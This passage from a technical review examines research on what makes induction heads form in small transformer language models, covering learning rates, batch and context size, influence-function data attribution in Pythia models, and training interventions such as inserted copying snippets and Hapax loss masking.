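When repetition is rare or very common, repetition and local dependency together determine whether induction heads form. Categories and the token distribution matter only near the boundary between forming and not forming, where the only table that produced induction heads was the one most like a natural language. Zipfian data also stood out in Chan and colleagues' image experiments.

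The role of local dependency is less certain than the table suggests. The three tables without it also made the next token much harder to predict, with an entropy of 9.5 to 13.3 bits compared with 6.2 to 6.5 for the others, so two properties changed together. The result also depends on the metric. At the highest level of repetition, models trained without local dependency had low prefix-matching scores but high logit attribution and good recall, so they learned to copy. The label "no local dependency" is a little misleading at this level, because forcing 90% of repeated tokens to keep their old successors creates a strong dependency within each sequence, regardless of the underlying table.

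### Why longer contexts help here and hurt in recall tasks

Induction heads formed later with longer lists in Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, but in natural text they formed after fewer training steps when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference by separating three effects of a longer context: each training step covers more tokens, the text contains more repeated pairs, and the relevant earlier token is harder to find. The first two effects dominate in natural text, while the recall task shows the third more directly.

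The first two effects probably level off, and the third could then outweigh them. In a separate series with the batch fixed at 128 and contexts from 64 to 4,096 tokens, the heads seemed to form later again at the longest contexts. The three-seed runs are consistent with this. From a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, doubling the context reduced the number of steps by a factor of only 1.1, while increasing the batch to 128 reduced it by a factor of about 1.5 per doubling. Doubling either one doubles the tokens in each step, but only the longer context adds distractors.

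Aoyama and colleagues describe this account only as plausible. They have not shown that the difficulty of the search causes the reversal, or that the reversal occurs in other settings. If the account is correct, their formula applies only to the range in which longer contexts still help.

### The learning rate

Changing the learning rate can delay induction heads or prevent them from forming, even when the text, batch size and context size stay the same. In *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, Qu and Liu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, at three learning rates. One set of runs kept the rate constant from the first step, and another raised it to the same value over the first 100 steps, which is called warmup.

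| Learning rate | Constant from the start | After a 100-step warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | No heads | No heads |
| 0.0006 | No heads | Heads formed |
| 0.006 | No heads | No heads |

Smaller learning rates make less progress per step, so Qu and Liu gave them proportionally more steps, from 500 at the highest rate to 50,000 at the lowest. At the highest rate, extending the run with warmup from 500 to 5,000 steps did not help. At the middle rate, a 100-step warmup led to the fastest formation of the lengths they tried, and lowering the rate later in training made little difference. They describe the work as an early exploration, and "faster" here could mean either a shift to an earlier step or a steeper slope.

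This matters for the batch and context formula because Aoyama and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0005 throughout and spent 1% of each 1-billion-token run, or 10 million tokens, on warmup. That warmup lasted about 9,800 steps with a batch of 16 and a context of 64, nearly half the time before the heads started to form, but only 19 steps with a batch of 512 and a context of 1,024. The long warmup may therefore account for some of the delay in the settings with few tokens per step. A different schedule could also explain the formula's large error for OLMo.

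Other experiments also found that the learning rate matters, but their results for batch size don't match the formula. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that a larger learning rate made copying emerge earlier and more strongly. But models with three different batch sizes all learned to copy after about 38,000 steps, whereas the formula predicts fewer steps for larger batches. In Howe's artificial language, batch size mattered more than the formula suggests. Halving it made the wait between the previous-token head and successful copying 2.35 times as long, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. That wait was usually about a sixth of the whole time to formation, so formation must have come considerably later too. These studies measured copying instead of the first rise in attention, and they used different data and learning rates. The batch-size exponent of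 0.37 probably applies only to the settings where Aoyama and colleagues measured it.

Changing the architecture can also shift when induction heads form, even with the same training data, as Olsson and colleagues showed with smeared keys. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes another small change to attention that lets a model learn induction heads much faster and with fewer layers.

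### Earlier heads and the final loss

Aoyama and colleagues examined whether settings that make induction heads form earlier also produce better models. They compared the training step at which the heads emerged with the loss on new text at the end of training. They tested every model on 64-token chunks so that models trained on longer contexts had no advantage.

With a context of 1,024, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64 the loss rose again, and beyond 128 the point at which the heads formed hardly changed. The loss also followed a V shape across context sizes, with the lowest loss at intermediate sizes. The researchers relate this to the idea of a critical batch size. Averaging over more text makes each update more accurate, but only up to a point, and with a fixed amount of text, a larger batch also means fewer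 updates.

The V therefore doesn't show whether forming induction heads early helps or hurts a model. Batch size affects both when the heads form and the loss, and it could affect each separately. To test whether the timing itself matters, researchers would have to change when the heads form while keeping the number of updates and the amount of text the same, then follow the models to the end of training.

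## Tracing formation to training documents, then removing or duplicating them

Aoyama and colleagues selected text by whether it contained a repeated pair of tokens. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (ICML 2026), Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan instead started with an induction head and estimated how much each of about a million training samples contributed to it. They then retrained the model with the most influential samples masked or duplicated. The retraining is the more important evidence because the estimates depend on several approximations.

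### Estimating one sample's influence on one head

The direct way to measure a sample's effect is to leave it out, train again and compare. For a million samples, that would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, replace the retraining with a calculation. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss R. Now give one sample z a little extra weight ε:

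$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)\big]$$

The slope must be zero at the new minimum too. For small ε, this condition determines how the weights move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the sample's loss, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. The weights move in a direction that lowers the loss on z, and they move furthest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. For a single weight with a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4, an ε of 0.01 moves the weight by −0.005. With a curvature of 0.5, the same ε moves it by −0.04.

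The effect on any measure f of the model follows from the chain rule:

$$I(z,f)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Researchers usually take f to be the loss on some test text. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced it with a probe of the head's copying, similar to logit attribution. On M random sequences that repeat, the probe adds up how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct token $y_t$ at each position t:

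$$f=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\big\langle r_t,\,U_{y_t}\big\rangle$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the head's output at position t and $U_{y_t}$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for the correct token. A positive influence score means giving the sample more weight should make the head copy more strongly.

They also restricted every gradient to the head's own query, key, value and output matrices, so the score covers only a sample's direct effect on that head. A sample that strengthens the previous-token head also helps the induction head, but the score leaves out this indirect effect.

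The remaining difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which would have about 200 trillion entries for all of Pythia-14M. Even for one head's query and key matrices, which have 8,192 weights in total, it has 67 million. Chen, Luo and Pan used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices. One contains how the inputs to the weights vary together, and the other contains how the gradients at their outputs vary together. For the query and key matrices, these have 16,384 and 4,096 entries. EK-FAC then uses the gradients of individual samples to correct the steepness in each direction. The researchers treated queries and keys as one block because attention depends on their product. They scored values and outputs separately and added the three results.

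The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. A model whose induction heads are only starting to form is far from one, so the formula is at best approximate, and the ranking needs an independent test.

### Retraining with the top samples masked or duplicated

Chen, Luo and Pan trained the four smallest Pythia models from scratch, using the official settings and data order but saving many more checkpoints. In each model, they chose a strong induction head and scored every sample in a stretch of training that included the head's formation. A sample is one training sequence of 2,048 tokens, and each training step uses 1,024 samples.

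| Model | Steps covered | Samples scored | Top samples duplicated | Inserted at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 600 |

In the masking runs, the researchers discarded the gradients from the top samples (80,000 for the 160M model). In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies at the step shown. For the 14M model, they did this before any of the originals had appeared in training. At the usual batch size, 100,000 samples would fill about 98 steps. In the control runs, they masked or inserted randomly chosen samples instead.

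Masking the top samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those samples sped up the heads' formation. The random controls had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which the researchers scored with a different probe, the average attention to the preceding position.

In most cases, the masked and duplicated runs ended with similar scores, so the interventions mainly affected the timing of the rise. Chen, Luo and Pan did not fit emergence points or slopes, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the rise starting earlier or later and how much from it being steeper or shallower. They describe the top samples as necessary for the circuit, which is too strong if most models eventually form equally good heads without them.

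The researchers ranked training samples by their effect on logits but tracked the heads with a prefix-matching score, so the test is not circular. They also checked the result by showing the model a random pattern A B C and later A B, then measuring how far the logit for C fell when they removed the head. This measure put the runs in the same order as prefix matching did. The ranking of samples was also similar across random seeds.

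In the two larger models (70M and 160M), duplication lowered the head's score before raising it. The researchers interpret the dip as a sign of faster formation, but a sudden block of unusual text could also have temporarily disturbed the head. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger, whereas no head's score in the 14M model changed by much more than 0.1. In larger models, the curve for one chosen head may therefore poorly reflect how the whole circuit changes.

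### The smallest models form their heads later than predicted

These runs can also be used to check Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which predicts that formation starts at about step 390 in every Pythia model. Chen, Luo and Pan meant each window to cover the rise of the score from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. Three of the windows start at step 0, so only their ends are very informative about timing. The ends come earlier in larger models, from about step 2,000 in the 14M model to step 800 in the 160M model.

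The scores at the end of each window, without any intervention, mostly confirm this order:

| Model | End of window | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | step 2,000 | 0.43 |
| 31M | step 1,200 | 0.47 |
| 70M | step 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 160M | step 800 | 0.51 |

The 160M model had a higher score at step 800 than the 14M model had at step 2,000. The 70M model is harder to rank because its score was still below 0.4 when its window ended.

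The formula predicts when the rise starts, while these windows end near the top of it. For the 160M model, the prediction and the window are compatible, since a rise that starts around step 390 could well reach 0.5 by step 800. But in a longer run, the 14M model's score rose steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000, about three times later than predicted, and the difference in definitions can't explain a gap that large.

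Aoyama and colleagues left the two smallest Pythia models out of their fit, so their finding that size makes no difference may hold only above some minimum size. One possible reason is that the 14M model's residual stream has only 128 dimensions, compared with 768 in the 160M model, which could make tokens harder to tell apart. Nobody has tested that explanation here. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* gives a single date of about step 1,000, but it used only eight checkpoints from all of training, which is too few to settle the question.

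### What the top samples look like

Many of the highest-ranked samples for the 14M model are text that a person cleaning a dataset might throw away:

| Type | Content | What recurs |
|---|---|---|
| XML | Colour settings for a computer terminal | Long blocks of encoded characters, nearly identical for each colour |
| Code | A short PHP class | Variable names and keywords |
| LaTeX | A question about topological spaces | Mathematical commands and symbols |
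| Database | Courses at a Romanian university | The same coordinates and a very long web link |
| Junk | "Aczg" over and over | Everything |

In the XML file, a model can copy most of each colour entry from the previous one, so the repetition is highly reliable in Aoyama and colleagues' sense.

Pythia's training collection, The Pile, contains a lot of text like this. It is more repetitive on average than CC100 and also more uneven. Aoyama and colleagues found that reliability had a standard deviation of 0.28 between its 64-token sequences, compared with 0.09 in CC100, so ranking samples from The Pile can turn up more extreme ones. Heads trained on ordinary web pages might depend on less extreme material.

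Influence was also uneven across samples. Among those with positive scores, the top 10% accounted for about half of the total, so a sample in that group had on average about nine times the influence of one outside it. Other samples had negative scores, so giving them more weight should weaken the head, but the positive scores outweighed these.

The same samples tended to influence several induction heads. When the researchers scored the top 100,000 samples for one induction head in the 14M model on the other heads, the scores were roughly ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. Interventions based on one head's ranking also changed the other induction heads. The selected text therefore promotes induction generally, and does not just have a large effect on all the weights.

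Chen, Luo and Pan also ranked samples for two larger models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples included tables of months and values, alphabetical word lists and phrases such as "chewable tablets" with small variations. The researchers suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to repeated structure as well as repeated tokens. They base this on a few examples, and because they did not retrain these models, there is no evidence that the samples affect how the heads form.

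### Matching the repeated pairs

If the ranking only finds text with many repeated pairs, counting those pairs would work as well and take far less computation. To test this, Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set without using the influence scores. It had the same repeated token pairs and triples as the top samples, and matched them in entropy (how unpredictable the text is) and source type. Duplicating the original top samples still had the strongest effect.

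Short repeats are therefore not the whole explanation, but the control doesn't rule out other kinds of repetition. Two texts with the same repeated pairs and triples can still differ in whether they repeat passages of several hundred characters, how far apart the repeats are, or how often something new follows a repeated token. Any of these differences could make a sample more useful to an induction head. The experiment doesn't show which other property matters.

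The researchers also ranked samples only by their effect on where the head attends. The samples chosen this way sped up formation less than those chosen with the full probe. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that matching and copying each take time to learn.

### Why the heads kept growing with 95% of the samples masked

Influential samples are spread evenly over training, so a special batch of text is unlikely to be what triggers induction heads to form. Chen, Luo and Pan also replaced the top samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14M run with top samples from earlier and later steps. Replacements from both earlier and later steps worked better than random samples.

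The heads kept developing with 95% of the samples masked for 100 steps. This is less surprising given that the remaining 5% of a batch is still about 51 sequences, or 105,000 tokens. If useful text is spread evenly, those sequences will include some of it.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. With a batch one-twentieth the size, formation takes about three times as many steps, so 100 masked steps would advance it about as much as 33 normal ones. A 67-step delay would be hard to see in a rise that takes 800 steps. The formula was fitted to the start of the rise, so applying it to the middle is only an approximation. It is consistent with the random controls, though, since masking a random 10% of samples should add only about 4% to the number of steps.

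In Chen, Luo and Pan's account, every batch pushes the weights a little towards induction, and the score rises sharply once enough of these pushes have built up. Useful samples push harder, so the rise takes fewer steps to arrive. The models of Reddy and of Singh and colleagues explain how a steady push can have a sudden effect.

### When the model sees the text matters too

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the influence of training examples changes sharply as induction heads form, which seems at first to contradict this picture. They began with a small network that learned the features of eight living things. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". A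 single influence score for the whole of training would hide this reversal.

Lee and colleagues object to ordinary influence functions for the reason given above, that a partly trained network has not settled at a minimum. Their alternative doesn't need the inverse Hessian. They add small random changes to the weights around a checkpoint, many times over, and record whether the losses on two samples rise and fall together:

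$$\text{influence}(i,j)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L_i(w),\,L_j(w)\big)$$

Here a negative number means that training on one sample helps with the other, because the two losses move together. (In Chen, Luo and Pan's scores, the helpful samples are the positive ones, since they measure the strength of copying instead of a loss.)

The theory predicts a peak during an abrupt change. Suppose the weights have a probability π of being in the new state and 1 − π of being in the old one. The covariance then gains an extra term:

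$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where Δ is the difference in a sample's average loss between the two states. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when both states are equally likely and only 0.09 when one has a probability of 0.9. Samples whose loss changes most between the states produce the largest peak.

In the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, influence between repeated tokens began to change at about step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000, and weakened after that. Step 128 is much earlier than the rise Chen, Luo and Pan measured in the same architecture. Some of the early change may come from common word pairs, which a model can learn to predict without an induction head.

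Lee and colleagues trained their own 14M model, saved it every 100 steps, and tested it on random sequences that repeated once. Influence between the repeated parts of different sequences jumped as the induction heads formed, while influence between the unrepeated parts stayed low. The heads' scores began to rise shortly before the jump, so the jump could not serve as an early warning of their formation.

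They also tested timing directly in a model with 3 million parameters. For 500 steps at a time, they quadrupled the loss weight on tokens that completed a repeated pair. Every run had the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Without the extra loss weight, the heads formed at about step 7,000.

| When repeated pairs counted extra | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Delayed, or no stable heads |
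| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Little change in timing |
| From step 3,000 | Faster formation, as early as step 5,000 |

The same intervention could delay induction heads or bring them forward by about 2,000 steps, depending on when it happened. The experiment used only one set of starting weights, so the exact boundaries between helpful and harmful periods could easily differ in another run.

The two papers mostly answer different questions, because Chen, Luo and Pan varied where in the data the samples came from, while Lee and colleagues varied when the model received the extra training. A repetitive document from late in the data can be as useful as one from early on, even if neither helps an untrained model. The even spread of useful samples also comes partly from the method. Chen, Luo and Pan's algorithm scores all the samples with one set of weights, and Pythia's training text had been shuffled,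 so there was little reason for useful samples to cluster.

Chen, Luo and Pan's insertion times also fit Lee and colleagues' results. In the 14M model, they inserted the duplicates at step 900, about three-quarters of the way to the start of the rise. Lee and colleagues found that extra weight helped at a similar relative point and did harm much earlier. Because extra weight at the start delayed the heads, the idea that repeated text steadily brings them closer probably applies only once the model is ready to form the circuit. Chen, Luo and Pan did not try inserting the samples near the beginning of training.

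### Generating new samples from the patterns

Finding influential documents normally means training a model and then scoring its data, which took 11.6 GPU-hours for the 14M model and 47.3 for the 160M. Chen, Luo and Pan tried to reuse the results from the smallest model. They gave its top 2,000 samples to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and asked it to describe the structure of each text without its subject matter. This produced about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a small program for each pattern to generate new samples.

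The researchers inserted 100,000 of these samples into the 14M model's training, 20,000 into the 31M and 70M models', and 10,000 into the 160M model's, at the same steps as before. The table gives the induction scores at the end of each window:

| Model | Source of the patterns | Ordinary training | With generated samples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
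| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

With patterns from the 14M model, the score rose by about 0.05 in every case. The percentages differ mainly because the starting scores differ. The 160M model improved less with its own patterns than with those from the 14M model. The researchers take this as evidence that the same structures promote induction at every size. But the comparison rests on one pair of scores, and the ranking could simply be noisier in the 160M model, where roles move between heads.

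The table gives scores at a fixed step, so a higher score could mean that the rise started earlier, was steeper or ended higher. If the 14M model's score was still climbing at its average rate, a gain of 0.05 would correspond to a lead of about 130 steps. The ordinary model might then have caught up soon afterwards, as most did in the masking and duplication experiments. The table is evidence that the heads were further along by the end of the window, but not that they would stay stronger.

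Chen, Luo and Pan compared generated samples with real top samples and random ones in a larger set of 14M runs. They inserted between 12,500 and 100,000 of each, either all at once after step 900 or spread over the next 500 steps. The generated samples worked better than the real ones up to 50,000 samples, but worse at 100,000. The researchers attribute the reversal to a lack of variety in the generated samples. These follow 900 patterns, so 12,500 samples repeat each pattern about 14 times, and 100,000 repeat it about 111 times. Real documents contain more noise but also more varied words and structures. The 14M result in the table used 100,000 generated samples, the amount at which real documents would have worked better.

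Spreading the samples out was consistently better for real text, perhaps because a solid block of unusual documents disrupts the rest of training. For generated text, spreading them out helped with smaller amounts but not with the largest, and the researchers don't explain why. In three Pythia models, the insertions didn't noticeably change the loss on Wikipedia text or the scores on a test of factual knowledge.

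### In-context learning moved with the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan also tested whether the models became better at using context. Their in-context learning score, measured on Wikipedia text, subtracted the average loss over the first 50 tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token, so the scores are not directly comparable. Masking the top samples weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and duplicating them strengthened both.

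Olsson and colleagues had found that the two rise together during ordinary training. Here the two also moved together, in both directions, when the researchers changed the data, which is better evidence of a connection. Chen, Luo and Pan call it direct causal evidence but acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible.

The most obvious confounder is the data itself, because changing which samples the model learns from affects more than one head. Highly repetitive documents favor any mechanism that uses earlier text, so training on them could improve the in-context learning score through other heads or the MLPs while also strengthening the chosen induction head. The matched control doesn't address this, because it tests which samples strengthen the head, not how the head affects the rest of the model. To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, an experiment would need to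 keep the repetitive text in training while preventing those heads from forming.

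## Adding artificial copying sequences, and withholding the reward for copying

Two research teams changed how much a model gains from copying during training, then tested its in-context learning on a range of tasks. Sabry and Belz (2025, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*) added short sequences that a model can predict only by copying. Kerem Şahin and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) kept the repetition in ordinary text but ignored the loss wherever copying would have given the right answer. This comes close to training on repetitive text while preventing induction heads from forming.

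### Mixing copying exercises into ordinary text

Sabry and Belz's method, Bi-Induct, uses snippets of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. An induction head can predict nearly all of the second half, although the first half is unpredictable. As a control, they made snippets whose second half repeats the tokens in reverse order. In a third version, they chose between the two kinds at random.

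While training on text from The Pile, they inserted a snippet before each text sequence with probability

$$m(t)=0.5\,\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)$$

where t is the number of text tokens so far and T is the planned total. The probability therefore starts at one half and falls steadily to zero, for an average of one snippet per four text sequences. They put most of the snippets early because induction heads form early.

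The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. All models of the same size trained for the same number of updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text. Each snippet is only 41 tokens long but may have displaced more text than that, because Sabry and Belz chose not to pack snippets and text tightly together.

Sabry and Belz measured the heads only at the end of training, so their results don't show whether the snippets shifted the emergence point or changed the slope. When they write that induction heads emerged "earlier" in the two smaller models, they mean in earlier layers. For Sabry and Belz's batch and context sizes, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that heads start to form after about 110 million tokens, or 4% of the way through the smallest model's training, so a measurement at the end would miss even a large shift.

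The final measurements were mixed. The table shows the number of layers whose best head had a positive induction score, using the most successful snippet version at each size. The perplexities are for forward copying.

| Model | Layers with some induction, text only | Layers with some induction, with snippets | Perplexity, text only | Perplexity, with snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 21.8 | 25.8 |
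| 0.5B | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| 1B | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

The snippets reliably increased induction-head activity only at the two smaller model sizes, though Sabry and Belz omit this limit from their summary. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on text had induction heads in more layers, and its early layers had higher scores than those of any snippet model.

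The snippets made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, although the effect shrank from 18% in the smallest model to 6% in the largest. Backward snippets did about as much harm as forward ones, so the harm probably had little to do with induction itself. Some of it may have occurred because the snippets displaced ordinary text, as Sabry and Belz acknowledge. The backward snippets didn't produce heads that copy backwards, and the highest score for such a head in any model was about 0.04. Training on a pattern therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will form a head for it.

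### More heads without better few-shot learning

Sabry and Belz tested the models on few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and then a new question. On 14 standard benchmarks, the average score of the best model trained with snippets was always within 0.3 percentage points of the text-only model's. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the two smaller models did about as well when trained with snippets as without, and the 1-billion-parameter model did clearly better without them.

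They then removed the highest-scoring induction heads from the finished models and measured the change in average accuracy on the simpler tasks:

| Model | Text only, induction heads removed | Text only, random heads removed | Forward snippets, induction heads removed | Forward snippets, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
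| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did the most damage in models trained without snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on text alone produces a few heads the model depends on, which they call "load-bearing", while adding snippets produces extra heads that can substitute for one another. They argue that a head's score is a poor indicator of whether the model depends on it.

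Deleting random heads raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17%, which suggests that the removal results are very noisy. Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, which must mean one head per layer, since no layer had more than 24. In the text-only models, most of those heads had no positive induction score, so the drops in accuracy can't all come from removing induction heads.

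Bi-Induct's schedule may also have worked against it, because the method is strongest at the first step. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, putting extra weight on repeated pairs too early delayed induction heads. Saved checkpoints would show whether the early snippets made the heads form earlier, later or at the same time.

### Training on something else before text

Another way to give a model a head start is to train it on artificial or simplified data before text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that this can reduce the amount of text a model needs. However, starting with a language of exactly repeated strings did not help for any length of training they tried. They did not measure induction heads.

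Fittschen and colleagues did measure them, and compared English with two other kinds of starting data. One was English with every word replaced by its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". The other was Shuffle-Dyck, the most useful language in Hu and colleagues' experiments. It has 64 types of brackets. Every opening bracket must eventually be closed, but brackets of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". After this first stage, the models trained on English with a new vocabulary, as in the transplant experiments.

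| First-stage data | Induction heads carried over | Largest reduction in perplexity | Reduction after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | About 30% | About 4% |
| Parts of speech | Yes | About 17% | 0% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | No | About 15% | About 5% |

Models whose first training stage used English or parts of speech formed induction heads earlier than ordinary models did. Repeating the second stage with different seeds produced the heads in nearly the same places. Three runs without a first stage had no induction heads in common, even though they started from the same weights.

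Shuffle-Dyck produced no induction heads in the first stage and did not make them form sooner in the second, probably because the bracket following any given bracket is close to random, so repetition in this language has low reliability. The benefit of Shuffle-Dyck came from something other than induction heads, and peaked before any of the models had them.

That benefit also lasted longer. After 300 million words of English, the model that started with Shuffle-Dyck had a perplexity of 32.2, compared with 32.9 for the one that started with English and 33.2 for a model with no first stage. Fittschen and colleagues did not test whether few-shot learning improved too.

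### Masking the words that copying would predict

Şahin and colleagues call their method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the input unchanged, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if it completes a pair that has already occurred in the same context:

$$\mathcal{M}=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some}\ i<j\,\}$$

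The set contains the masked positions, and $x_j$ is the token at position j. In the sentence "Ada Birch met Ada Lovelace before Ada Birch left", with each word as one token, the rule masks only the second "Birch":

| Token to predict | Pair it completes | Pair seen before? | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch (first time) | Ada Birch | No | Yes |
| Lovelace | Ada Lovelace | No | Yes |
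| Ada (third time) | before Ada | No | Yes |
| Birch (second time) | Ada Birch | Yes | No |
| left | Birch left | No | Yes |

This withholds the reward for copying and also penalises it, because the loss leaves out the predictions that copying gets right but includes the ones it gets wrong. At "Lovelace", an induction head would favour "Birch", and at "left" it would favour "met". Both mistakes raise the loss. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, the tokens that count towards the loss have a reliability of zero. The model can even lower its loss by giving less probability to whatever token followed the current one earlier, so training pushes it away from copying.

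The main experiment compared two models with 1 billion parameters, both with Pythia's design and training settings. They trained on 41.7 billion tokens from The Pile, of which Hapax masked 13.2 billion, or 31.7%. Losing almost a third of the training signal could have weakened the model in general, so the researchers also trained a control model that masked the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the three models could complete repeated random sequences with these accuracies:

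| Training | Copying accuracy | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Masking tokens at random had little effect, so the damage to copying came from the particular tokens that Hapax masked. The higher loss comes largely from repeated text, which the Hapax model predicts badly.

### What happened to the heads

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Only one did so in the Hapax model, and its score rose gradually, over about 1,800 steps. Under Hapax, most heads' scores therefore rose more slowly and ended lower. Şahin and colleagues did not fit emergence points, so the size of any shift in timing is unknown. Two further runs of each kind gave similar results, with eight and nine heads above 0.8 under ordinary training and one and two under Hapax.

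Prefix-matching scores alone overstate how much copying remained. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Such heads are not induction heads, and one would expect the masking rule to encourage them.

Some prefix matching survived, perhaps because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a long word. Later heads can then pick up the information by accident. To test this, the researchers took the output of an early layer that contained a previous-token head and inserted it into an untrained model. Without any training, the highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded most also had the highest scores at the end of ordinary training.

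Masking worked better than two more direct attempts to prevent the heads. In the first, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for the attention pattern of an induction head. When they applied it to ordinary training text, prefix matching fell, but the models still learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position that also carried the information. In the second, they reset the weights of any head that scored above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. The models kept learning to copy in both cases because copying still lowered the loss.

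### Which in-context tasks suffered

Şahin and colleagues divided few-shot tasks into two kinds. In an extractive task, the answer to the new question is somewhere in the question itself, as when the model has to pick the first word in a list. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce the answer, as when it gives a country's capital after seeing other countries with theirs. The table shows accuracy with five examples in the prompt:

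| Task | Kind | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five words | Extractive | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Find the person named in a text | Extractive | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Colour or animal: pick from five words | Extractive | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Name a country's capital | Abstractive | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | Abstractive | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Translate a word from Spanish | Abstractive | 7.0% | 11.7% |
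| Label the sentiment of a text | Abstractive | 64.6% | 17.4% |

Hapax did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks that showed a clear difference between the models. On 34 abstractive tasks, the averages were close, at 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. Hapax did much worse on sentiment because the task has only a few possible labels, so the right one has usually appeared in the examples. The ordinary model can copy that label, while Hapax has learned to avoid it.

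The researchers repeated the test with examples that never contained the right answer, so the models could not copy it from them. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model's rose to 22.1%. On sentiment, the ordinary model scored 2.7% and the Hapax model 36.8%.

These figures suggest that a model can copy much less and still do abstract tasks, but they don't necessarily mean that Hapax makes it better at them. When the right answer is never among the examples, a model that avoids repeating earlier answers has an advantage, whether or not it understands the task better. The same is true of translation and past tenses, where the right answer would rarely be in the examples anyway.

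They also appeared at about the same time. In the two extra runs of each kind, accuracy when the examples did not contain the answer stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose together in the Hapax and ordinary models. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave a similar result, with averages of 23.0% for ordinary training and 25.2% for Hapax when the examples could contain the answer.

Hapax did not eliminate copying, however. At the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model still completed random sequences about a third as accurately as the ordinary model. A stricter version also masked near-repetitions, such as a word that differed from an earlier one only by a leading space. This version masked 52.5% of all tokens and cut copying by 89%, but average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%. That decline may have come from losing more than half of the training signal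 rather than from the loss of copying.

### The loss score mostly measures copying

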